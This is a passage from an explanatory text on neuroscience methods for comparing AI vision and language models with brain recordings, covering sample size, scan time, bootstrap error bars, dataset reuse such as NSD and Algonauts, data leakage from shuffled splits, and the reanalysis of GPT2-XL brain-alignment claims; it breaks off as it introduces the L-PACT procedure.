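The main objection to deep studies is that a few people can't show how common a result is, even if they all agree. Smith and Little suggest that if ten of twelve people show an effect, a researcher could call this significant by a binomial test. But the 95% confidence interval for the share of people with the effect runs from 52% to 98%. With 42 of 50 people, almost the same proportion, it narrows to 71% to 93%.

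*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns that underpowered studies usually miss true effects and exaggerate those they find. Smith and Little's defence of small studies applies only when each person gives hundreds or thousands of responses. Three people with ten minutes of data each would give neither precise individual results nor a sound estimate for the population.

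Smith and Little themselves recommend more participants when the aim is to estimate population values, when repeated testing changes the effect, as with the misleading sentences, or when each person can give only a little data.

### Why some brain studies need thousands of people

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, analysed three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. A brain-wide association study looks for links between differences in people's brains and differences in a trait, such as cognitive ability or mental health. These links were tiny. In 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the strongest 1% exceeded 0.06.

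With 25 people, chance alone can shift such a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction. Small studies therefore tend to report large correlations that later studies can't reproduce. Even with nearly 2,000 people, only a quarter of the correlations replicated in a second group of the same size, using the usual 5% significance threshold in both groups.

A model comparison can need far fewer people than the thousands in these figures, because each picture supplies a data point within each person. In an association study, each person supplies only one data point, a brain measure paired with a trait score. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n for n data points, or 0.20 with 25 people and 0.03 with 1,000 pictures. Correlations in model comparisons can also be much larger, such as the 0.45 that DINOv3 reached in its best voxel. Marek and colleagues say that within-person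 studies can work with small samples, and that averaging 25 people is enough to map the typical functional organisation of the brain.

Their warning does apply if researchers use model scores to study traits. For example, a paper might claim that a language model predicts brain activity better in skilled readers than in weak readers. Each participant contributes one brain score and one reading score, and eight people are far too few to establish a weak relationship between the two scores.

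### Longer scans or more people

Association studies also have to choose between scanning more people and scanning each person for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, measured this trade-off for 76 traits and other personal characteristics in nine datasets. They derived a formula in which prediction accuracy depends on 1/N and 1/(N × T), where N is the number of people and T is the scan time per person. Adding people reduces both terms, whereas longer scans reduce only the second.

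For scans of up to about 20 minutes per person, scan time and the number of people were almost interchangeable. Beyond that, the number of people mattered more. In one dataset, 200 people with 14-minute scans gave an accuracy of 0.33 for predicting cognitive ability. Increasing the group to 700 people raised this to 0.45, while extending the scans to 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40.

Longer scans can be cheaper than adding participants, because each new participant brings costs for recruitment, testing and other scans. Ooi and colleagues compared 108 scenarios, with scanner fees of $500 or $1,000 an hour and other costs of $500 or $1,000 per participant. Thirty-minute scans were the most cost-effective on average, saving 22% compared with ten-minute scans. Fifty-minute scans still saved 18%, so scanning for too long wasted less money than stopping too early.

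They also worked out the best scan time for a budget of $1 million and a scanner fee of $500 an hour:

| Other costs per person | Best scan time | People the budget covers |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 34.5 minutes | about 1,270 |
| $5,000 | 159.3 minutes | about 158 |

The half-hour optimum does not apply to model comparison, because 30 minutes allows only 400 showings. But the fixed costs per person still matter. If recruiting, screening and making a head cast cost $2,000 per person, they would cost $6,000 for three people and $100,000 for fifty, which is more than the 100 hours of scanning would cost.

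McIntosh (2026), in *Commentary on Ooi et al. 2025*, welcomes the result but points out that longer scans only make the existing measurement more precise and can't show whether brain connectivity is a stable trait. Similarly, in model comparison, recording another 50 hours of responses to photographs would make a model's score on photographs more precise, but wouldn't test how well the model predicts responses to films or speech.

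### Generalising to new people and new pictures at once

Researchers usually want a result to hold for other people and other pictures, so its error bar has to account for chance in the choice of both. Suppose model A is unusually good with animals, and the test pictures happen to include many of them. Every participant's data will then favour A. Adding participants makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the advantage A got from the pictures.

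Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good across 1,000 stimuli, drew a smaller set of stimuli for each experiment, and tested for a difference between the models. When the tests treated only the people as a random sample, the false-positive rate rose with the number of people, reaching 60% with 40 people, whereas a valid test would have stayed at or below 5%. For the same reason, three people who see the same test pictures are not fully independent tests of a model, which weakens the argument that each person is a separate replication.

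Their solution for RSA is a two-way bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between experiments by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected:

1. Draw as many people as the study has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the same number of pictures as in the study, also with replacement.
3. Rebuild the dissimilarity matrices for these people and pictures. Leave out any comparison of a picture with itself, because every model would get it right.
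4. Calculate the difference between the two models' scores.
5. Repeat this many times and take the variance of the differences.

This simple version makes the error bar too wide because it counts measurement noise three times. Resampling people already includes the noise once, and so does resampling pictures. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by running the bootstrap in three ways and combining the variances:

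corrected variance = 2 × (people only + pictures only) − both

Suppose the choice of people contributes a variance of 1, the choice of pictures 4, and noise 1, in units of 0.0001:

| What is resampled | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.014 |
| Pictures only | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0.022 |
| Both, uncorrected | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 | 0.028 |
| Both, corrected | 2 × (2 + 5) − 8 = 6 | 0.024 |

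If one model beats the other by 0.04, the gap is 1.6 standard errors using the corrected standard error, which is too small to tell the models apart. Resampling only people would make the same gap look convincing, at 2.8 standard errors.

In simulations based on a neural network, the corrected method gave accurate error bars with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli. With very few people, resampling underestimates how much people vary, although the published software adjusts for this. The final test is also stricter for small groups, because its degrees of freedom are one less than the number of people or stimuli, whichever is smaller. To be significant at the 5% level, a difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors with three people, 2.4 with eight and 2.0 with fifty. With three people, it is usually better to resample only the stimuli and limit the conclusion to those three people.

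Schütt and colleagues found that extra data helped most along whichever dimension varied most. In their simulation, pictures varied most, but the simulated people differed only in where their voxels lay and how those voxels weighted the network's features. Real people differ in more ways. A pilot study can estimate how much responses vary across people and across pictures before the laboratory commits its budget.

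The same reasoning applies to encoding models, but their error bars usually come from the test data alone, so they leave out the uncertainty from fitting the weights to one particular set of pictures. Schütt and colleagues suggest that researchers could adapt the bootstrap to include this uncertainty.

### How scores grow with more brain data

In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) measured how much extra data improves encoding models, using more than 600 vision networks and eight datasets from people and monkeys. The noise-corrected score on held-out pictures rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pictures used to fit the linear mapping, so each doubling added about the same amount.

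Suppose each doubling of the number of pictures raises the score by 0.03. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 pictures then raises it by 0.09 and takes about nine more hours per person. Raising it by another 0.09 requires 64,000 pictures in total and another 70 hours per person.

Training the networks on more images also raised their scores, but this gain levelled off. Of the changes that Gokce and colleagues studied, adding brain data to fit the mapping had the largest effect. Scores based on different amounts of fitting data are therefore not directly comparable. A network fitted on 20,000 pictures could outscore one that has better features but was fitted on only 2,000.

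The curves they fitted to the results have this form:

score = E − A × F^(−α)

F is the number of pictures used for fitting, E is the score with unlimited data, and A and α set how quickly the score approaches E. E was around 0.8 for the Natural Scenes Dataset. It was 1.0 for THINGS fMRI and MEG, which would mean that a linear mapping could eventually predict everything repeatable in the response. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since the average score with all the THINGS fMRI data was only 0.46. The safer conclusion is that scores for the brain data have not levelled off yet, unlike those for the odd-one-out choices.

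Data from several people can partly make up for having little from each. Gokce and colleagues trained a small module that selects useful parts of a network's activations, shared it across participants, and gave each person a separate linear readout. The shared module did better than modules trained separately for each person on all six datasets they compared. It also did better than the usual separate linear mappings on the Natural Scenes Dataset (0.72 against 0.69) and THINGS fMRI (0.49 against 0.46), but worse on THINGS MEG (0.41 against 0.45).

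In decoding, however, which works backwards from a brain recording to the picture, earlier research cited by Gokce and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from more data per person rather than more people. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (Ye, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained models directly on between 2,585 and 63,401 fMRI recordings. More recordings generally helped, especially for larger models. But the models were tested on predicting characteristics such as age, sex and medical diagnoses, so the results are weak evidence about how many people a model comparison needs.

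### Three compromises for 100 hours

A laboratory can show most pictures once for fitting and repeat a smaller set for testing. The table reserves 400 test pictures with three showings each and applies the earlier formula for the extra error:

| People | Hours per person | Fitting pictures per person | Extra error from fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 18,800 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 8,800 | 0.05 |
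| 20 | 5 | 2,800 | 0.17 |

Four people are the best choice for building detailed individual models. Using eight raises fitting error only slightly and gives a better idea of whether a result is consistent, but still can't show how common it is. Twenty are better for a claim about people in general, because the two-way bootstrap becomes accurate at roughly that number. A shared mapping may recover some of the precision lost by having less data from each person.

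In all three designs, everyone should see the same test pictures so that researchers can compare people. The fitting pictures can differ from person to person, as most pictures did in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Eight people would then provide responses to 70,400 different fitting pictures instead of 8,800, at no extra scanning cost.

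## Reusing an existing dataset

Recording a dataset like the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) would cost several hundred thousand dollars in scanner fees, but the existing one is free to download. Most researchers who compare models with the brain therefore use recordings that someone else made. Reuse also makes results easier to compare across papers. If two models are tested on the same recordings, a gap between their scores can't come from a better scanner or more attentive participants.

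A public benchmark also fixes the scoring rule. Brain-Score, for example, ranks models on a public leaderboard by how well they match brain data. The Algonauts Project runs a similar contest every two years. The 2019, 2021 and 2023 editions used still images and short videos (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025, *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*). The 2025 edition supplied films and the fMRI responses of four people in the CNeuroMod project, with almost 80 hours per person (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025, *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge*).

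Vision research relies heavily on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, call it the most widely used dataset in computational visual neuroscience and say that hundreds of projects used it within three years of its release. Many of these projects use the same part of it. *Mind captioning*, which turns brain activity into text, and *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction* (2026) both analyse participants 1, 2, 5 and 7, with 8,859 pictures for fitting and 982 for testing. Even if two methods both succeed on this split, the evidence comes from the same four people.

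Three research groups found areas in NSD that respond selectively to pictures of food. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one group's analysis, but it can't show whether people outside the dataset have these areas too. One of the three papers, *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, therefore tested four new people with greyscale food pictures on scrambled backgrounds. All four had food-selective areas next to the face area. NSD had also shown less consistent food responses in parietal and frontal cortex, but these did not replicate with the new pictures.

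### What to check before using a dataset

**Task and instructions.** NSD participants looked at a dot in the centre of each photograph while judging whether they had seen it before. CNeuroMod participants moved their eyes freely during the films and had no task. The two datasets therefore suit different questions, even for the same model. Allen and colleagues used one NSD trial sequence for everyone, with the shared pictures in the same positions. Some of the agreement between participants on these pictures could therefore come from memory or tiredness, which a model can't predict from the picture.

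**People and repeated pictures.** Participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 completed all 40 sessions, and the others completed 30 or 32. Using only the first four gives more data per person but weakens any claim about consistency. Even if all four agree, the sign test gives a p-value of only 0.125, compared with 0.008 for all eight. The choice of people also determines which of the 1,000 shared pictures are available for testing:

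| People | Test pictures | Showings of each picture |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 907 | at least 1 |
| All 8 | 766 | at least 2 |
| All 8 | 515 | 3 |
| 4, common split | 982 | 2.8 on average |
| 4, all 40 sessions | 1,000 | 3 |

The common split has 24,980 trials for fitting and 2,770 for testing. The total, 27,750, equals 37 sessions of 750 trials, so the split probably dates from before the last three sessions became public. A set of preprocessed NSD files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, comes with a warning to use the folder "new_test" because "test" predates the release of all the sessions. Papers that use different versions have slightly different test pictures and noise ceilings.

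**Processed version.** In the third and cleanest version of the NSD responses, signal makes up 36% of the variance in a typical visual voxel after averaging three showings, so the highest possible correlation is 0.60. Dividing a score from the noisier first version by this ceiling would make the model look worse than it is. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* names the exact file it used, so other researchers can reproduce the analysis. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* repeats its analysis with the second version and gets similar results, an easy check that more papers could include. The choice of version also matters for other datasets. BOLD5000's *Dataset Download* page lists two releases and recommends the second, which contains five processed versions.

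**Consent and licence.** Participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset gave written consent, and the team removed identifying details from the data. The Center for Magnetic Resonance Research's *Terms and Conditions* allow use only for research and education. Users may not pass on, sell or monetise the data, or look for participants' health information. The terms apply to everyone on a team, and the Hugging Face page requires users to have accepted them. A company that wants to use the recordings to develop a product should ask the centre first.

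### Bias in the photographs

The NSD photographs come from Common Objects in Context (COCO), a dataset widely used in computer vision. Its labels cover 80 kinds of object in the NSD pictures, such as cars and skateboards, and people appear most often. At least 90% of each participant's pictures contain two or more of these categories, which makes it harder to tell which object a voxel responds to. If most pizzas lie on tables, for example, a response to tables can look like a response to pizza.

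The photographs in NSD are less varied than their number suggests. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, mapped them by the content of their captions and found about 40 clusters, each of which a single word could describe, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The number is approximate because they judged it by eye from a two-dimensional map. A model that separates these clusters well can get a high score on NSD even if it handles other material badly.

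A network's training data may also include the test photographs. The network may then have better features for those photographs than for new ones, even though it wasn't trained on any of the brain recordings. *Pixels to Voxels* (2014) checked for this by comparing small versions of its fMRI pictures with the photographs used to train its network. Only 5 of 1,386 pictures appeared in both, too few to matter much. The check is harder for a network with as many training images as DINOv3, and impossible for outsiders if the developer keeps the training data private. Researchers can then test the network on pictures made after its training ended.

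### When test pictures resemble fitting pictures

Allen and colleagues looked for near-duplicates by shrinking every photograph to 40 × 40 pixels and correlating the shrunken versions. They inspected the 500 most similar pairs and replaced one picture in each of 38 pairs. This method removes copies and neighbouring video frames but would keep two different photographs of a surfer on a wave. Shirakawa and colleagues used a measure of how similar pictures look to people and found that test pictures in NSD often closely matched pictures used for fitting, in layout as well as subject.

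They then studied what this does to the reconstruction of pictures from brain activity. They examined two methods that translate brain responses into the features of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, and then use an image generator to produce a picture. Both methods had given impressive results on NSD. Shirakawa and colleagues tested them in three ways:

1. They applied the methods to Deeprecon, a dataset whose fitting and test pictures show different categories. The results looked realistic but were often wrong, and even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic scenes. An older method worked on both datasets.
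2. They compared the CLIP features predicted for each NSD test picture with the features of the true picture and of all 8,859 fitting pictures. The true picture was almost never the closest match.
3. They removed one whole cluster, such as skiing, from the fitting data and tested on pictures from that cluster. The predicted features often pointed to the correct cluster in 0% of cases, where guessing would give 2.5%. Performance was much better when they removed the same number of pictures but left every cluster represented.

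The third test gives the strongest evidence because it changes only the overlap. It suggests that the methods mostly recognised familiar categories and the generator filled in plausible details.

A popular measure, how often a prediction is closer to the true picture than to another randomly chosen test picture, failed to reveal the problem because it often stayed above chance even with the cluster removed. For instance, a prediction of a snowy mountain is wrong for a picture of a skier, but still closer to it than to a picture of a pizza. Choosing the best of several attempts can also mislead. Shirakawa and colleagues still got convincing examples when they shuffled the brain data, generated five images per picture and kept the one most like the original.

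Encoding models work in the opposite direction, but similar pictures can help them too. Suppose half of the repeatable variance in a voxel comes from differences between clusters. A model given only each picture's cluster, which always predicted the average response to that cluster, would reach a brain score of √0.5, or 0.71, even though it could not tell one giraffe photograph from another.

Researchers can test for this without new recordings by holding out unusual photographs. The synthetic-image study grouped the NSD responses into 15 clusters, removed the most distant cluster from the fitting data, and tested encoding models on 284 photographs from it. The models scored lower on these than on ordinary held-out photographs.

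### NSD-synthetic

A stricter test uses out-of-distribution images, which differ systematically from the data used for fitting. For NSD-synthetic, the same eight people each returned for one more session and saw 284 controlled images of this kind. Of these, 112 show spiral gratings (curved stripes), 64 show coloured noise and 40 show single words. The rest include greyscale scenes, the same scenes upside down or as line drawings, and patterns of noise. Researchers fit an encoding model on the NSD photographs and test it on these images without refitting.

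Gifford and colleagues found that scores were clearly lower on the synthetic images, for both early and higher visual areas. Noisy recordings can't explain the lower scores, because signal made up about 36–80% of single-trial variance across visual cortex for the synthetic images, compared with 20–60% for the photographs, and the team adjusted the scores for the noise ceiling.

The drop in scores depended on the kind of image. A vision transformer (a common type of image network) predicted 40% of the explainable variance for altered scenes, about as much as for ordinary photographs, but only 13% for spiral gratings. An average over all the images would mostly reflect gratings and coloured noise, which make up 62% of the set, so separate scores for each kind of image are more useful than one overall figure.

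Some of the difference in scores between photographs and synthetic images comes from how the scanning sessions are divided. In the usual NSD test, fitting and test responses can come from the same session and share its peculiarities, whereas responses to the synthetic images always come from a separate session. When the team took fitting and test photographs from different sessions, the score on photographs fell by 6.5 percentage points, while the score on synthetic images changed by only 0.2 points. Studies that report a drop should therefore take fitting and test responses from different sessions in both tests.

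The synthetic images also changed which model came out ahead. The team compared AlexNet, an older image network, with a vision transformer. It also compared ResNet50, trained on labelled images, with MoCo, which has the same architecture but was trained without labels.

| Networks compared | Visual areas | Better on photographs | Better on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and vision transformer | Lower | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
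| AlexNet and vision transformer | Higher | Vision transformer | Vision transformer |
| ResNet50 and MoCo | Lower | MoCo | MoCo |
| ResNet50 and MoCo | Higher | ResNet50 | MoCo |

The order reversed in two of the four rows. The largest difference between AlexNet and the transformer rose from 10 to 25 percentage points, and the largest between ResNet50 and MoCo rose from 5 to 10. This is good evidence that a ranking on photographs may not hold for other images, but two pairs of networks are too few to estimate how often it changes.

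It is less clear that the models that scored best are more brain-like. MoCo's training included greyscale and blurred pictures, which are closer to the synthetic images, and Gifford and colleagues suggest that this may explain its advantage. Most of the images activate early visual areas more than higher ones, so the results for higher areas are less certain. The test also evaluates the fitted weights as well as the network, so a network could have the right features for spiral gratings and still fail, because photographs contain too few such patterns for the regression to learn the correct weights.

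### Other out-of-distribution tests

The 2025 Algonauts challenge extended this kind of test to films. The 262 teams fitted their models on six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films. They could practise on season 7, but the organisers chose the winner by the accuracy of its predictions for unfamiliar kinds of film. *TRIBE* (2025) describes the winning model.

| Test material | Baseline model | TRIBE |
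|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Unfamiliar films, average | 0.09 | 0.21 |

On the new films, the baseline's correlation fell by 55% and TRIBE's by about a third. TRIBE still reached 0.19 on a cartoon and 0.17 on a silent Charlie Chaplin film, so it had learned more than patterns specific to one sitcom. These are raw correlations, however, so some of the fall could come from noisier responses to the new films.

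When models are tested on stimuli unlike those used for fitting, their accuracy at predicting brain activity can fall by more than the differences between models. *Brittle Brain Encoding* (Harel, Paugam and colleagues, 2025) used fMRI from five people playing *Super Mario Bros.* It predicted their brain activity from a network trained to play the game, an untrained copy of that network, and the contents of the game console's memory. On new recordings of familiar levels, all three did similarly well, explaining about 30% of the variance in the best regions. On two levels left out of the fitting data, all three did much worse, and for most participants the fall was larger than any gap between the models. The console's memory isn't a plausible model of the brain, so a good score on familiar levels is not enough to show that a model works like a brain.

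The choice of stimuli can also affect whether a model's brain score is related to its other abilities. Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared 70 image networks in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* to test whether more brain-like networks also cope better with unusual images. For early visual areas, networks that coped better with changes in texture were more brain-like with both natural and synthetic stimuli. For higher areas, similarity to the brain was related to robustness only when the researchers measured similarity with synthetic stimuli. Researchers can also test reconstruction methods on *NSD-Imagery*, which contains brain activity recorded while people imagined pictures.

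### How a test set wears out

A held-out test gives a fair score the first time someone uses it. If researchers try many models on it and keep the best, the winner's score will tend to be too high, because they have selected partly for luck. Suppose many models all have a true score of 0.30, and chance features of the test set shift each model's measured score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best of 10 models will score 0.315, the best of 100 will score 0.325, and the best of 1,000 will score 0.332. A better model, with a true score of 0.31, would usually score lower than the best of the 100. On a new test set, each winner would score about 0.30.

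Real models resemble each other, so their errors are partly correlated and the inflation is smaller. But it can build up over time, because researchers tend to copy the methods that scored best in earlier papers, including choices that only happened to suit the 982 shared NSD test pictures. This can happen without any team doing anything wrong, and the number of failed attempts is usually unknown.

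A hidden test set, for which the organisers keep the brain responses private, solves part of the problem because nobody can fit a model to those responses directly and every entry is scored the same way. However, each returned score reveals something about the responses. The 2025 Algonauts challenge allowed unlimited submissions during practice but only ten per team in the final week. This limits how much one team can learn, but 262 teams with ten attempts each could still make 2,620 submissions.

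Gifford and colleagues planned to keep the leaderboards open indefinitely after the contest, with unlimited submissions. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* that their model had the highest average score on the leaderboard for unfamiliar films in November 2026. A leading score is still useful for comparing prediction systems, but when entrants can submit as often as they like, it is weaker evidence of performance on new films than a first submission would be.

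Hiding the responses also doesn't remove bias in the stimuli or increase the small number of people. Season 7 of *Friends* has the same main characters as the first six seasons, and both Algonauts leaderboards use data from the same four people. Some hidden data also become public eventually. For example, the *Natural Scenes Dataset* (NSD) page in the Registry of Open Data on AWS describes a small portion of NSD as held back for later release.

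Teams can keep a test set useful for longer by choosing the network layer, penalty and brain regions on a separate part of the fitting data, and by scoring only the final model on the test set, once. They should also report how many versions they tried. Eventually a field needs new recordings, but these can be small. At $998 an hour and two booked hours per person, one extra session for eight people, as in NSD-synthetic, would cost about $16,000 in scanner time, roughly 3% of the estimated cost of the main NSD recordings.

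## Ruling out other explanations of a high score

A model can predict new brain data well for reasons that have little to do with how people think. The best-documented case is a 2021 study of language, in which a team led by Martin Schrimpf compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, accounted for all the explainable variance in one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, and even untrained networks with random weights did surprisingly well. The team concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer, the design behind most language models, may be somewhat brain-like.

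Later reanalyses traced much of this success to how the team split the data and to simple properties of the text, such as sentence length.

### How neighbouring moments leak answers

Brain recordings are autocorrelated, meaning each moment resembles those just before and after it. The blood response is slow, and the scanner and the participant's alertness also change slowly. Text is autocorrelated too, because neighbouring sentences usually share a topic.

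Suppose a person reads three passages of four sentences each, and one voxel gives these made-up responses:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Passage B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Passage C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The person was sleepy during passage A and alert during passage B, so their responses to the two passages differ for reasons unrelated to the text. In a shuffled split, the researcher picks test sentences at random, such as A2, B3 and C2, with responses of 3, 9 and 4. Someone who has never seen the text can predict each response by averaging the responses to the sentences just before and after it, which are in the fitting data. These predictions, 2.5, 8 and 4.5, correlate with the true responses at 0.98.

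In a contiguous split, the researcher holds out a whole block, such as passage B, and fits only on passages A and C, where the average response is 3.5. Predicting 3.5 for every sentence in passage B misses both the higher level of the responses there and their rise and fall.

A language model's activations for a sentence also depend on the sentences before it, so neighbouring sentences have similar activations. The regression can use this similarity in the same way, by learning to predict similar responses for neighbouring sentences.

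*LITcoder* (2025), a software library for building encoding models, supports both shuffled and contiguous splits. In its tests, shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones, and removing the samples next to each boundary further reduced the leak between training and test data. *Neuroprobe* (2025), a benchmark of recordings from electrodes inside the brain, adds two stricter splits, in which the test data come from a different film or a different person than the training data.

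### The reanalysis of three language datasets

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the datasets from the 2021 study. One dataset was recorded with electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes placed directly on the brain.

| Dataset | Recording | People | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI | 10 | 627 written sentences in 168 short passages |
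| Fedorenko | ECoG | 5 | 52 written sentences of eight words each |
| Blank | fMRI | 5 | 8 spoken stories |

The team extended the work in a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. The journal version appeared in April 2026 as *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026).

To measure the leak, the researchers built a control model with no linguistic content. It represents each sentence as a list of numbers, one for every sentence in the dataset. The number is largest at the sentence's own place in the list, smaller for its neighbours in the same passage, and zero for all other passages. The second sentence of the first passage might be (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, …). Lists for sentences in different passages don't overlap, so the control model can't predict anything when whole passages are held out.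 With shuffled splits, it did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets.

Two models with equal scores could still predict different parts of the response. The researchers therefore fitted GPT2-XL and the control model together and calculated how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance the control could account for:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both − R² of control) / R² of GPT2-XL

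R² is the share of variance that a model explains in held-out data. Suppose GPT2-XL explains 4% alone, the control explains 3%, and both together explain 4.5%. GPT2-XL then adds 1.5 percentage points to the control. That is 37.5% of the 4% it explains alone, so the control accounts for the other 62.5%. In the real data with shuffled splits, the control accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's explained variance on Pereira, over 50% on Fedorenko and nearly all of it on Blank.

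Shuffling also changed which layers looked most brain-like. On the Pereira dataset, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. Feghhi and colleagues found that the two sets of scores correlated across the 48 layers at −0.93 in one Pereira experiment and −0.76 in the other. A study that used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layer could therefore have ranked the layers in almost the reverse order.

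The journal version confirmed the reversal on Pereira, with correlations from −0.60 to −0.86 depending on how the researchers combined the activations for each sentence. The layer rankings on Fedorenko were similar under both splits (correlations of 0.52 to 0.61), probably because ECoG signals are less autocorrelated than fMRI. Results on Blank were mixed.

Several of the main findings from 2021 did not hold with contiguous splits. Among models that use context, better next-word prediction was no longer associated with higher brain scores. Models that use only the preceding words, like GPT2-XL, no longer consistently scored higher than models that use the words on both sides.

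Part of GPT2-XL's earlier advantage came from representing each sentence by its last token's activations. With this method, 51% of comparisons on Pereira significantly favoured models that see only preceding words, even with contiguous splits. Averaging or summing all the tokens' activations reduced that share to less than 10%.

### Sentence length and position

Contiguous splits don't remove patterns that recur in every passage. If brain activity is always higher for the first sentence, for example, a model can learn this from some passages and use it to predict activity in others. Hadidi and colleagues tested for such patterns with a second control model, which contains only position and word rate. For Pereira, these are a sentence's place in its passage and its number of words. For the spoken stories, they are the time since the story began and the number of words in each two-second interval.

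These features accounted for more than 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in each dataset. Adding the untrained network to them did not significantly improve predictions for any voxel, electrode or brain region. The untrained network's scores are therefore poor evidence that the transformer design is brain-like.

An untrained network can carry this information because of how it processes text. Feghhi and colleagues explain that a function in its first layer turns values that average zero into values that average slightly more than zero. When researchers add up the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, the total therefore grows with the sentence's length. If each token contributes 0.3 on average, a sentence of 10 tokens totals 3 and one of 20 tokens totals 6. GPT-2 also adds to each token a set of numbers that depends only on the token's position. In an untrained network these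 numbers are random, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences at the same position in different passages get similar activations.

The trained network contains more information, but simple features explain most of its success. The 2024 analysis added features to the regression one group at a time, using contiguous splits. Static word embeddings (third row) give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears.

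| Features | Variance explained, Pereira experiment 1 | Variance explained, Pereira experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Sentence position and length | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Also static word embeddings | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Also word senses and sentence structure | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| Also GPT2-XL | 3.2% | 4.5% |

In the journal version, position, word rate and static word embeddings accounted for over 85% of what trained GPT2-XL explained on the Pereira dataset. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% on the Fedorenko dataset and nearly all of it on the Blank dataset. Results were similar for three other language models.

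Brain responses can involve language processing even when a simple control predicts them. In the Fedorenko recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. A feature that counts words predicts this rise well, but the rise may still reflect understanding. Similarly, the control model for autocorrelation probably captures some real language processing, because sentences in the same passage share a topic. The controls show that these datasets can't separate the explanations, so a high score is weak evidence for any one explanation.

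Correlations within language can also make a brain seem to predict upcoming words. Earlier studies had found that a word's embedding predicts brain activity before the word begins, especially when the word is easy to guess. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis on the sound of the speech instead of the brain recording. The embeddings predicted the earlier sound too, and in natural speech they did so better for words that were easy to guess. The embedding of "Holmes", for instance, can predict the sound of "Sherlock" because the two words often occur together. A sound can't anticipate the next word, so these patterns alone don't show that the brain does.

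### How far the criticism reaches

Some findings hold up under contiguous splits. GPT2-XL still predicted brain responses above chance in all three datasets, and models that use context still scored higher than static word embeddings. However, two of the datasets have only five participants, so even if all five show above-chance prediction, the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. In separate recordings of eight people listening to a story, *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) removed the effect of word rate and found that surprisal still modestly predicted activity in language areas.

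Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed with the 2025 preprint's criticism of shuffled splits but worried mainly that readers would apply it to the whole field. He listed more than a dozen studies from several laboratories that had used contiguous splits or separate test stories, though he acknowledged that the list reflected the work he knew best. Many fMRI studies since 2016 had also included word rate as a control.

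He also pointed out that the three datasets are small and unusual. Other studies had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in much larger samples, with fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95, and in a few participants who each listened to five hours of stories. The reanalysis also covered only areas that respond more to sentences than to nonsense words. Activity there may stay high throughout a sentence, which would leave less variation for a language model to predict.

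Hadidi and colleagues address several of these points in the journal version. They reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found only one with shuffled splits. Their abstract now states that many studies avoid these faults, which the preprint's abstract did not. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets and say that the wider evidence on next-word prediction is mixed but leans positive.

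They also acknowledge that small, noisy datasets put large networks at a disadvantage. Each layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 features, but the larger Pereira experiment has only 384 sentences, so the regression has to estimate more than four weights per sentence. Position and length need only five weights in total. With more data per person, the gap between the network and the simple features could be larger.

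The reanalysis is therefore strong evidence against specific claims based on these datasets, but weak evidence about language models in general. Readers may have to look at a paper's code to check whether it has the same problem, since only one of the eight studies that the team identified as using shuffled splits clearly said so.

### L-PACT: four tests at once

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposed a much stricter procedure called L-PACT. It consists of four tests:

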